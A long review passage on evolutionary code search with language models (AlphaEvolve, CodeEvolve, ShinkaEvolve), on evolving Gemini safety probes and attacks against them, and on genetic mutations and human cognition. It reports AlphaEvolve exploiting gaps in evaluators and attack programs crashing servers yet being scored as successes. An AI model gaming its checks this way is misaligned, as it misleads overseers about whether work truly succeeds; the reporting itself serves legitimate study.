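| A program that searches for ways to multiply small matrices | The fewest multiplications it found, over several random starts | 48 multiplications instead of 49 for two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers |

The job-assignment function is only seven lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The function gives the machine a score of

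$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. A machine on which the job would take half of both resources scores −3. One on which it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. The function therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors stand idle.

AlphaEvolve started from the function Google was already using, and the rest of the scheduler limited the harm a bad edit could do. The function ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a poor version might waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Engineers created this tolerance by the way they divided up the system, so evolution did not have to produce it.

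AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But Google's other design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in more fields. The system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve routing efficiency by 10.4%.

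Google DeepMind's post does not give the sizes of the evolved programs or the amount of computation needed to score them. The percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how good the starting point was. A network that succeeds 14% of the time has far more room to improve than delivery routes that engineers have already optimised heavily.

### Searching for mathematical constructions

This method suits mathematical problems whose solution is an object that a computer can check, such as an arrangement of spheres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on a set of more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. For example, in 11 dimensions it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, where the previous record was 592.

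In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases, improved on them in several, and fell short of them in some.

In most of these experiments, the evolved program was a search procedure rather than the mathematical object itself. It had a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Procedures that made large changes tended to do well early on, while those that made fine adjustments tended to do better later.

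Beating the best published result on one problem about functions cost only a few dollars in language-model fees. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price was 15 to 30 times lower, so the total cost was roughly a tenth as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

The form of the score mattered as well. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders, rather than by the number of touching pairs, made the search faster and more successful. The distance score rewarded each small improvement, while the number of touching pairs would stay the same as two cylinders moved closer together, until they met.

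A program can also score well without solving the problem. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator can check it only at a limited number of points. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes produced solutions that exploited such gaps in the checking. Weak tests make harmful mutations look neutral in ordinary software, but in an evolutionary search they can make those mutations look like improvements, and selection then spreads them.

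Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, it at first found only poor solutions. When the researchers told it how good a solution was possible, without saying how to build one, it immediately found much better solutions and eventually matched the known result. Users who were experts in a problem always got better results than other users. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding new combinations of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

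### Probes that improved less than expected

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, with more modest results, to improve a safety probe for Gemini, a small classifier meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the model's internal values. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that started from a simple working probe and scored about 2,500 alternative designs. The score combined missed attacks and false alarms on validation data.

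Kramár and colleagues then tested the final probe on different data. The table compares it with the type of probe the search started from.

| Error on test data | Starting design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error, weighted by importance | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks disguised with known tricks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as part of a story | 43.4% | 27.6% |
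| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The evolved probe was better overall, but its improvement was smaller on the test data than during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Training the same design twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs partly selects for lucky runs. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied only through normally distributed noise, the best would score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Scoring each design over several training runs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

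The search also made the probe miss more attacks disguised with known tricks and raise more false alarms on very long prompts. The search's score did not include either kind of error.

A probe that Kramár and colleagues designed by hand had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.53% for the evolved probe. When they resampled their results, the hand-designed probe did better in 51% of the resamples, so the two were effectively tied. The hand-designed probe may be a demanding comparison, because the researchers were experts in the problem and had built several new designs.

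In a separate experiment, they used AlphaEvolve to write disguised attacks for testing the probes. Some of its early solutions were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

### What the successes share

Each of these searches scored candidates automatically, using an antenna simulator, replayed workloads or checks on mathematical objects, so no person had to judge each one. Where small improvements changed the score, selection could favor better candidates long before any of them was good.

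A working starting point helped in many cases but was not always necessary. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends starting with code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better. The job-assignment function and the compiler-generated code both started this way. But the antenna search started with random designs, and AutoNumerics-Zero started with empty programs. In both of these cases, the evaluator could run and score the starting point, and the target was small enough to build from scratch.

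People also chose the representation, the form that candidates could take. Lohn and colleagues specified four identical arms, and Real and colleagues chose which arithmetic operations a program could use. Users of AlphaEvolve mark which code it can change and decide whether to evolve a solution or a method of searching for one. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, describes experts who worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Setting up a first run may take much less time than learning what to ask for.

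None of the work on AlphaEvolve described here reports mutational robustness (R). Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's edits as informed by the logic of the parent program and by the user's advice. Because the edits are not random, the share that did no harm would be a different quantity from R.

Success does not show that most edits were harmless either. The program that found the 48-multiplication method was the product of 15 successive edits. If the search sampled 3,000 edits in total, those 15 would be one in 200. The other 2,985 could all have been harmful without preventing the result, because the search can simply discard them. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the loop to code for computing on encrypted data, only correct programs with high scores enter the archive. A search like this needs a supply of useful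 variants and a reliable way to reject the rest. (Whether it needs the evolutionary loop as well, or only a good language model and many attempts, is a separate question.)

Every evolved part with a reported size was also small: 12 numbers for one antenna arm, ten operations for 2^x, seven lines for the data-centre function and at most hundreds of lines in AlphaEvolve's larger tasks. Langdon's most mutation-tolerant trees had thousands to millions of nodes. The best evidence that evolution produces useful programs therefore comes from much smaller programs than the best evidence that evolved programs tolerate mutation. Google's scheduler is a large program, but AlphaEvolve could change only seven lines of it, so AlphaEvolve's success there isn't evidence of how the rest would respond to random changes.

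## What language models change as a source of mutations

A language model in a system such as AlphaEvolve receives the parent program, earlier attempts, their scores and a description of the goal before it makes an edit. Its edits, unlike random mutations, therefore depend on what the code does and what it should do.

### An informed edit and a random one

Few random mutations of the five-node program `x*x + x` produce x² + x + 1, but a language model given the target formula can add `+ 1` on its first attempt.

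Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, give a larger example from a real search. The program places points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. It uses simulated annealing, a method that moves points at random and accepts some bad moves, but fewer and fewer as a number called the temperature falls. In one edit, the model deleted a final stage of the search and changed four settings:

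| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 35 | 25 |
| Steps per restart | 250,000 | 280,000 |
| Starting temperature | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cooling factor | 0.99992 | 0.99993 |

These changes fit together. If the program multiplies the temperature by the cooling factor at every step, then over a whole restart the temperature falls to

$$0.99992^{250{,}000} \approx e^{-20.0} \quad\text{or}\quad 0.99993^{280{,}000} \approx e^{-19.6}$$

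of its starting value. The new version takes more steps but cools by nearly the same factor overall, and a comment that the model left in the code gives this as the reason for the slower cooling.

A random mutation would be very unlikely to do this. If it drew a new cooling factor between 0 and 1, the result would exceed 0.9999 only once in 10,000 attempts. Even a factor of 0.99 would cut the temperature to a billionth of its starting value within about 2,100 steps, and the program would accept almost no bad moves in the remaining 278,000.

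Many informed edits are also far too large to work by chance. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. On three mathematical problems, 86% to 94% of its edits spanned more than four-fifths of the code the model could change. Depending on the problem and the type of request, 4% to 28% of the programs it tested were better than their parents. In Schulte and colleagues' planted-bug experiment, about one random mutant in 800 fixed a bug. The gap is large, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

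This is why we can infer little from the success of these systems about how programs respond to random changes. A program could break under almost every random mutation and still be easy for a language model to improve, because the model can change one part and then adjust everything that depends on it. Programmers do the same, and their ability to extend a program isn't evidence that it tolerates random edits.

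Informed edits, like random ones, are less likely to help when the program is already good. When CodeEvolve refined programs for a circle-packing problem, 74% of edits to the weakest quarter of parents helped, compared with 13% of edits to the fittest quarter. Fisher's geometric model predicts a similar decline for random mutations as an organism approaches its optimum.

### Edits that change nothing

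Some model-written edits have no observable effect. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) examined 3,232 patches that three language models had suggested for five Java projects. They trained a small classifier, PatchCat, to sort patches into 18 types using a short summary of each. It labelled 2,711 of them (84%) "no change".

PatchCat's figure of 84% for "no change" is probably too high. About 37% of the suggested patches contained no code, so the model had failed to produce an edit. PatchCat also makes mistakes, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on only 66% of 218 patches it had not seen before. The researchers put 129 of those patches, or 59%, in "no change", which is a better guide than PatchCat's figure. The patches also came from earlier research, and newer models may return fewer empty answers.

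Even a reliable figure would not be comparable with mutational robustness, R. When a random deletion passes the tests, the program has tolerated a change to its code. An empty patch leaves the code unchanged, so a high share of empty patches is evidence about the language model, not the program.

### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with five language models writing the edits. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, and ten came from programming contests in which entrants compete for the highest score because nobody knows a perfect solution. Each run lasted 100 rounds. Another language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several. It chose exactly the same types as a human for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

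The most common type of edit was a change to numerical settings. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same calculation faster. For edits that added or removed an outside software library, the ratio was 3.58, but it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type that the automatic sorting did not identify reliably. Two-thirds of all edits belonged to more than one type, so these ratios cannot isolate the effect of any single type.

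Much of the numerical tuning did not need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and gave each to a standard optimiser, which could adjust the program's constants but not its structure. With 24 tests per program, the optimiser improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 were at least as good. In one case, the full run of 100 rounds had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from partway through reached 0.886. AutoNumerics-Zero is designed to leave such tuning to a separate search.

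Most edits also did not lead to the winning program. Out of about 100 edits per run, the typical winner was only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues went back to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score, so the winning edits did not depend on one lucky piece of code.

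### Returning to the same programs

A search can stop finding new programs because selection keeps choosing the same ones or because the source of variation keeps producing them. To separate these causes, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026). They had a language model mutate a small program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever it did.

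The programs were written in a small language with commands such as "if", "while" and "turn left", and they controlled an agent on a grid. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and structures each chain visited. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as whether the agent checks for a wall or a hazard, or turns left or right.

The experiment compared 150 chains of mutations by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 150 chains of ordinary genetic programming mutation, which replaces a random subtree with a new random one. The Gemini chains used 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

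| Source of mutations | Different programs in 300 steps | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Language model, all 50 wordings | under 100 in 71% of chains | under 20 in 87% of chains |
| Language model, most varied wording | 269 on average | 140 on average |
| Language model, wording with fewest structures | 52 on average | 1.7 on average |

The wording that produced the most varied programs asked for "exploratory modifications", and the one that produced the fewest structures asked for "a small mutation". 300 small random steps would usually take a program far from where it started, so the request for small changes does not by itself explain the lack of variety. The model instead kept returning to programs it had already written, often alternating between two of them. Some wordings with similar meanings gave very different results.

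The choice of model mattered too. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures, more than random mutation did. But Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and wording in this comparison. They also used a tiny language that probably appeared rarely in the models' training data, and did not measure whether the programs behaved differently.

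Repetition also occurs under selection. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds before. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, and the pattern appeared with all five models and all four systems. A repeated line does not always mean a repeated idea, since many versions of a program may need the same loop or return statement.

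Andreas Wagner's argument that robustness helps evolution in the long run depends on a population spreading across its neutral network. A language model that keeps returning to a few structures would explore little of that network, so designers who use one to generate mutations may need to add variety deliberately, through the prompts or the choice of parents.

### Searches with and without a population

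A language model can write good programs without evolution if someone asks it many times and keeps the best answer. Several groups have compared this with searches that reuse programs from earlier requests in later ones.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that keeps an archive of programs and chooses parents from it. In independent sampling, the model writes a new program from scratch each time. In sequential sampling, the model is shown a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. Across nine mathematical problems, independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling on six. The comparison was not quite even, because both simple methods used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while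 ShinkaEvolve mixed it with cheaper ones. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem.

Sequential sampling matched or beat the specialised system AIDE on six of ten machine-learning competitions, while independent sampling did so on only two. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to have helped in these competitions, even without selection for high scores.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 40 contest problems like those in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection. Every method got the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Independent refinement did best. It writes a program, revises it in light of its test results for up to six turns, and then starts again from nothing. It scored 158 points more than the paper's version of ShinkaEvolve and 133 more than independent sampling.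 Starting later attempts from the best program found so far made no clear difference.

Refinement was not always better than sampling. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods had similar scores. On ten contests held after Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ended, Xu and colleagues scored each method on each test case as a percentage of the best result any of their six methods reached. Independent sampling averaged 75.2% and independent refinement 73.2%, too small a difference to show which was better.

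*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes an even simpler form of evolution, with a population of one. The researchers ask a model for up to 512 edits to the best program so far, keep the best result, and repeat. On packing 26 circles into a square, only versions of this method reached the top score. It also did best on a problem about overlapping functions, but on one about sets of whole numbers it was no better than repeatedly editing the original program. Beck and colleagues also tried adding archives, separate subpopulations and programs chosen for variety, but only on the overlap problem, and none gave a significant improvement.

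They also added random noise to the model's weights to make its programs more varied, but ordinary sampling from the unchanged model found better programs. This fits Dufour and colleagues' finding that a model can usually produce equally useful variety without changing its weights.

The CodeEvolve ablations, which remove parts of the system to find out what they contribute, appear to contradict these results. Assumpção and colleagues compared their full system with a plain evolutionary loop and with "no evolution", in which every request to the model started from the original program. The full system keeps several populations that occasionally exchange programs, and it shows the model a program's ancestors and other programs for inspiration. The full system found the best single program on every problem. For packing 32 circles into a square, it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's published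 score. With 26 circles, the plain loop needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same score.

Assumpção and colleagues write that the full system also had the best average on every problem, but their appendix lists two exceptions, one on packing hexagons and one on spacing points in three dimensions. They ran each version three times, so the averages are uncertain.

### Where the results conflict

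The four comparisons differ in almost every part of their design.

| Comparison | Tasks | Language model | What the methods had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues | 9 mathematical problems | Gemini 2.5 | $20 per problem |
| Xu and colleagues | 40 contest problems | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600,000 tokens per problem, about $4 |
| Beck and colleagues | 3 mathematical problems | A different open model for each, with 20 to 32 billion weights | Number of answers from the model |
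| Assumpção and colleagues | 9 mathematical problems | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Number of programs tested |

Part of the apparent conflict arises because studies use the word "evolution" differently. In CodeEvolve, removing evolution meant that no improvement carried over to the next request. Beck and colleagues tested the same setup, which they called "repeated sampling", and also found it worse on two of their three problems. Independent refinement, which did very well in Xu and colleagues' comparison, keeps the better version at each turn, so it also involves inheritance and selection. Most of the evidence therefore supports revising a good program over starting afresh, at least on problems that reward gradual improvement.

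The main disagreement is over whether a varied population is worth the extra tokens it uses. Assumpção and colleagues counted the programs each version tested, regardless of prompt length. Xu and colleagues counted every token, and programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt. Within the token budget, ShinkaEvolve tested 27 programs per problem and independent refinement tested 54. Whether a population appears to help could therefore depend on whether programs or tokens are counted.

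Xu and colleagues also gave ShinkaEvolve twice as many tokens as FlashEvolve, their method that builds on the best program so far. ShinkaEvolve then tested more programs, 47 against 39, but still scored 108 points less, so token use doesn't fully explain its lower score. This suggests that its population was not making each program better, though the result may be specific to ShinkaEvolve, since CodeEvolve uses its archive differently.

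The evidence in favour of populations also depends on very small differences. AlphaEvolve's published score for packing 32 circles is 2.9379 and CodeEvolve's best is 2.9396, an improvement of 0.06%. Such gains matter for breaking records, but they are a weak basis for choosing a general search method.

Comparisons of ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling also conflict, and this conflict is harder to resolve. When Gideoni and colleagues let each method write 50 programs for each of ten contest problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, ShinkaEvolve scored about as well with 27 programs as independent sampling did with 96, so it seems to have gained more from each program. The two studies used different language models, and Gideoni and colleagues reported scores on public test cases, while Xu and colleagues used hidden ones. Pelleriti and colleagues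 found that public and hidden results can differ widely on these contests. In one of their ShinkaEvolve runs, the public score rose while the rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

A fairer test would give CodeEvolve's full system and Hill Sampling the same model, problems and number of tokens, but none of the four groups ran one. Until someone does, the case for keeping the best program and revising it is much stronger than the case for maintaining a population.

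### Hints, formulations and starting programs

The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes expert advice, such as placing circles carefully at the corners and edges. Gideoni and colleagues matched the best published ShinkaEvolve result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. But Beck and colleagues reached the same top score on this problem with and without the hints and starting code. On the overlap problem, removing the starting code made their results much worse.

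Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote one of the mathematical problems so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Under the old formulation, AlphaEvolve and every method they tested had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Under the new one, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large. People devised the better formulation, and it helped the simple methods as much as the complex one.

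A strong starting program can have a similar effect. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a program that packs circles into a square, keeping only the best version so far. The project broke ten records, for numbers of circles between 101 and 114, at a cost of $27.72. But the starting program had already beaten all ten before the model edited it, which suggests that the old records were weak, and it accounted for at least three-quarters of the total gain over them. The model's edits raised the combined score across the 12 test cases by about 1%, mostly in the first five rounds.

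## What genetic mutations do to human cognition

The human brain is the only evolved system known to have human-level cognition. Nobody can measure its mutational robustness, R, directly, because that would mean mutating people at random and testing the results. Geneticists instead compare people who already differ genetically. Any two human genomes differ at millions of positions, and each difference arose as a mutation, either in an ancestor or, much more rarely, in the person who carries it.

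### Common variants with tiny effects

A genome-wide association study tests millions of positions in the genome, one at a time, to see whether people with different versions of the DNA there differ on average in some outcome. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested about 10 million positions in 3,037,499 people for links to years of schooling, and found 3,952 variants with clear and largely separate links. Each extra copy of a typical variant went with a difference of 1.4 weeks of schooling. Even at the 95th percentile of effect size, the difference was only 3.5 weeks.

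The largest study of test scores so far covers 490,700 people. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, found 620 variants clearly linked to reasoning ability. A common variant typically shifts such scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale. About 172,000 of the participants had never taken the reasoning test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other variables. For people who had taken the test, estimates made this way correlated with the real scores at only 0.46. But the test is short, and people's scores correlate at only about 0.6 when they retake it.

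Okbay and colleagues added up these tiny effects to give each person a single genetic score. In one American sample, 70.7% of people in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 7.3% in the bottom tenth. But people with the same score varied so much that the score could not usefully predict how much schooling any one person had.

The effects also seem to add up. Okbay and colleagues found no common variant for which a second copy had a clearly different effect from the first. Genes could still interact in the brain, since the effects of small random changes to a language model's weights also largely add up, even though those weights interact.

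### What the links with schooling measure

A genetic variant can be linked to schooling without affecting the brain. Parents provide both a child's genes and the child's home, regions differ in both ancestry and schools, and people tend to marry others with a similar education. Family studies can remove most of this confounding, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits.

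When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' genetic scores into account, the link between a child's score and schooling fell by about half. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues combined family data from many cohorts in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2024). Common variants accounted for about 14% of the variation in schooling in the ordinary analysis, but 7% when they counted only the direct effects of a person's own genes. For cognitive tests, the figures were almost the same, at 18.6% and 18.8%.

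Cognitive test scores are therefore a better guide than years of schooling to how a variant affects cognition, even though the schooling studies are much larger. School results have the same problem. *Within and between family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (2025) attributes 10% to 65% of the genetic prediction of school achievement to environmental confounding, depending on the country and the children's age. Most of these studies include only people of European ancestry, so their estimates may not hold for people of other ancestries.

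### Single mutations with large effects

Some mutations do far more damage. Intellectual disability affects 1% to 3% of people, and *Identification of a Chinese patient with MTSS2-causing intellectual disability by WES reanalysis* reports that more than 2,000 genes are implicated in it. That is about a tenth of all human protein-coding genes.

One of them is *MTSS2*, which is active mainly in the brain and spinal cord. The first ten patients known to have the *MTSS2* disorder all had the same mutation, a change to one of about 3 billion DNA letters. It replaces one building block of a protein, and the altered protein interferes with the normal version made from the patient's other copy of the gene.

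The size of a mutation is a poor guide to the harm it does. Down syndrome, which *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* describes as the most common genetic form of intellectual disability, comes from a whole extra chromosome. A one-letter change in the gene *MTSS2* also causes intellectual disability.

No single gene accounts for many cases of neurodevelopmental disorders. *Phenotypic analysis of 11,125 trio exomes in neurodevelopmental disorders* describes a search for new mutations, which are present in a child but in neither parent. The search found 261 genetic causes that at least two children shared. The most common, mutations in the gene *KMT2A*, occurred in only 22 of the 11,125 children, and 130 causes occurred in just two children each. The list of genes is probably incomplete, because DNA sequencing typically gives a diagnosis to only 30% to 40% of people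 with developmental disorders, according to *Federated analysis of autosomal recessive coding variants in 29,745 developmental disorder patients*.

Studies of patients miss people whose mutations have milder effects. Chen, Tian and colleagues looked for these people among 454,787 adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study (*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, 2023). They focused on truncating variants, which cut a protein short and usually disable one of a person's two copies of the gene. Eight genes had a clear link to schooling, reaction time or reasoning. The table compares some of the study's results with the other effects described above.

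| Genetic difference | How common it is | Associated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a typical common variant linked to schooling | Common | 1.4 weeks of schooling |
| One truncated copy of *KDM5B* | 1 person in 1,900 | 1.51 years less schooling; reasoning lower by 0.55 standard deviations |
| One truncated copy of *CACNA1A* | 29 of 159,026 people | Reasoning lower by 0.82 standard deviations |
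| One truncated copy of *RC3H2* | 16 of 159,026 people | Reasoning lower by 1.13 standard deviations |
| Two disabled copies of *KDM5B* | Very rare | Intellectual disability |
| One changed letter in *MTSS2* | About ten known patients | Intellectual disability |

The figures for *RC3H2* and *CACNA1A* are based on very few carriers. They are probably somewhat too high, because a gene with so few carriers passes the statistical threshold only if its estimated effect is large.

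Most damaging variants are milder than these. Chen and colleagues also found that people with a truncating variant in any of the genes that rarely have one had, on average, only about 0.1 standard deviations less schooling than others. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) likewise found lower general cognition among adults with damaging variants in such genes.

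### Why an average is misleading

Many genetic differences therefore have tiny effects and a few have very large ones, but averaging over the population hides the large effects. A truncated copy of *KDM5B* is associated with about 79 fewer weeks of schooling, 56 times the effect of the typical common variant. But only one person in 1,900 has it, so the average loss across the population is 0.04 weeks, or about seven hours.

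*Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1.32% of positions in the genome can affect a typical brain-related trait, compared with 0.27% for other traits. If that is right, R, the share of random single-letter mutations that leave a trait unchanged, would be about 0.987 for a typical brain-related trait.

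Much of this tolerance comes from DNA that does little or nothing, like the inert code in Langdon's trees. Only about 10% of the genome appears to be functional. If all the positions that affect the trait are in that 10%, then R among functional positions is about 0.87. Neither figure measures the size of the remaining mutations' effects, which might range from shifting a test score by a hundredth of a point to preventing a child from learning to speak.

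### Selection removes the worst mutations

The variants that people carry today are not a random sample of mutations, because selection has already removed many of the harmful ones. Suppose a mutation arises at a rate μ per copy of the gene in each generation, and reduces the number of children its carriers have by a fraction s. New copies appear at the rate μ and selection removes existing ones at the rate s, so the mutation's frequency q settles near

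$$q \approx \frac{\mu}{s}$$

Zhu and colleagues use a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million for each position. At that rate, a mutation that leaves its carriers with 1% fewer children settles at about one copy in 800,000, and one that leaves them with half as many settles at one in 40 million. The formula assumes that one copy is enough to do harm and that selection is strong enough to outweigh chance.

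A study of common variants will therefore miss most of the mutations with large effects. Zhu and colleagues found that variants affecting brain-related traits are under stronger selection than others, so the only ones that become common enough for most studies to detect have very small effects. This does not show that selection favours intelligence itself, because a variant that affects test scores may also affect many other traits, and the method cannot identify which of them selection acts on.

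UK Biobank also underrepresents severe effects, because its volunteers are healthier and better educated than the British population, and someone with a severe intellectual disability is unlikely to have joined. New mutations are therefore more harmful on average than the variants these surveys find, so the mildness of common variants is weak evidence that a random change to the genome would be mild.

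### A mutation changes how the brain develops

A genetic mutation is more like a change to the program that builds and trains a neural network than a change to one of the network's weights. The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, while the brain has tens of billions of neurons and many trillions of connections, so there cannot be a gene for each connection. Genes instead affect how cells divide, move, connect and respond to experience. A mutation is usually present in every cell from conception, so it can affect the brain as it develops.

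Disabling one gene can change the activity of hundreds of others. *KDM5B* encodes an enzyme that helps control which other genes are active, and the gene is more active in the embryonic brain than in the adult one. Chen and colleagues studied mice with one or two disabled copies of the mouse version and found 723 genes whose activity had changed in the brain, with more changes in embryos than in adults. Mice with one disabled copy remembered places and objects less well than normal mice, and mice with two did worse still.

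Development also tends to reach the same outcome despite small differences in genes or environment, a tendency the biologist Conrad Waddington named canalization in the 1940s. (The canalizing rules in gene networks are named after this idea.) Canalization would explain how so many genetic differences can have so little effect on the adult brain. It has limits, though, since the *KDM5B* mice that lost one copy of the gene still had a measurable deficit.

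Evidence from children is consistent with some compensation. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, analysed the IQ scores of 6,495 British children aged 4 to 16. Children with more rare damaging variants had lower scores, but this link weakened as they grew older. Variants that change the DNA without changing a protein had no such link, which makes a statistical artefact less likely.

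The weakening could mean that affected children partly catch up. If so, it might help explain why some parents seem unaffected by a variant they share with a child who has a developmental disorder. But it could also mean that other influences on IQ become more important with age. Over the same years, the link between IQ and the children's genetic scores for education grew stronger.

The brain seems especially vulnerable to mutations that disrupt the control of many genes at once. Chromatin is the packaging that helps determine which genes are active, and Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that 83% of disorders affecting it involve intellectual disability. The harm depends on how much else the altered part controls, as with damage in Boolean networks.

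### Human-specific changes that affect brain growth

Genetic changes can also increase brain growth. The best-studied example is *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack. It began roughly 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending.

The neurobiologist Wieland Huttner and his colleagues added this gene to mouse embryos. It increased the number of cells that produce neurons for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and the normally smooth surface of the mouse brain sometimes developed folds. A reconstructed version without the single-letter change did not increase the number of these cells. In marmoset fetuses, the human gene produced a larger and more folded neocortex. Adult mice with the gene also had a larger neocortex and did better on a test of flexible memory.

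A group of genes called *NOTCH2NL*, also found only in humans, has a similar effect. These genes delay when stem cells in the developing brain turn into neurons, so the stem cells multiply for longer and eventually produce more neurons. People who lack the stretch of DNA around these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have unusually large ones. Both groups have a higher risk of developmental disorders.

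This is good evidence that small genetic changes can greatly affect how many neurons a brain produces, but much weaker evidence that any one of them improved human cognition. The marmosets were fetuses, so nobody could test their behaviour, and a better score on one memory test is little evidence of better language or planning. Humans and chimpanzees also differ at about 35 million single-letter positions and in many longer stretches of DNA, so *ARHGAP11B* may have been useful only in combination with other changes, such as those that let mothers and children supply a larger brain with energy.

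These genes also don't show what a typical mutation does. Geneticists found them by looking for differences that had survived for millions of years, during which selection removed a vast number of other mutations. These genes could have succeeded even if almost every random change to brain development is neutral or harmful.

### Whether harmful mutations explain the human range

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015), founder of the research group AI Impacts, rejects an argument people sometimes make about how fast AI will improve. They argue that the range of human ability must be narrow because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical, so AI will pass through that range almost at once.

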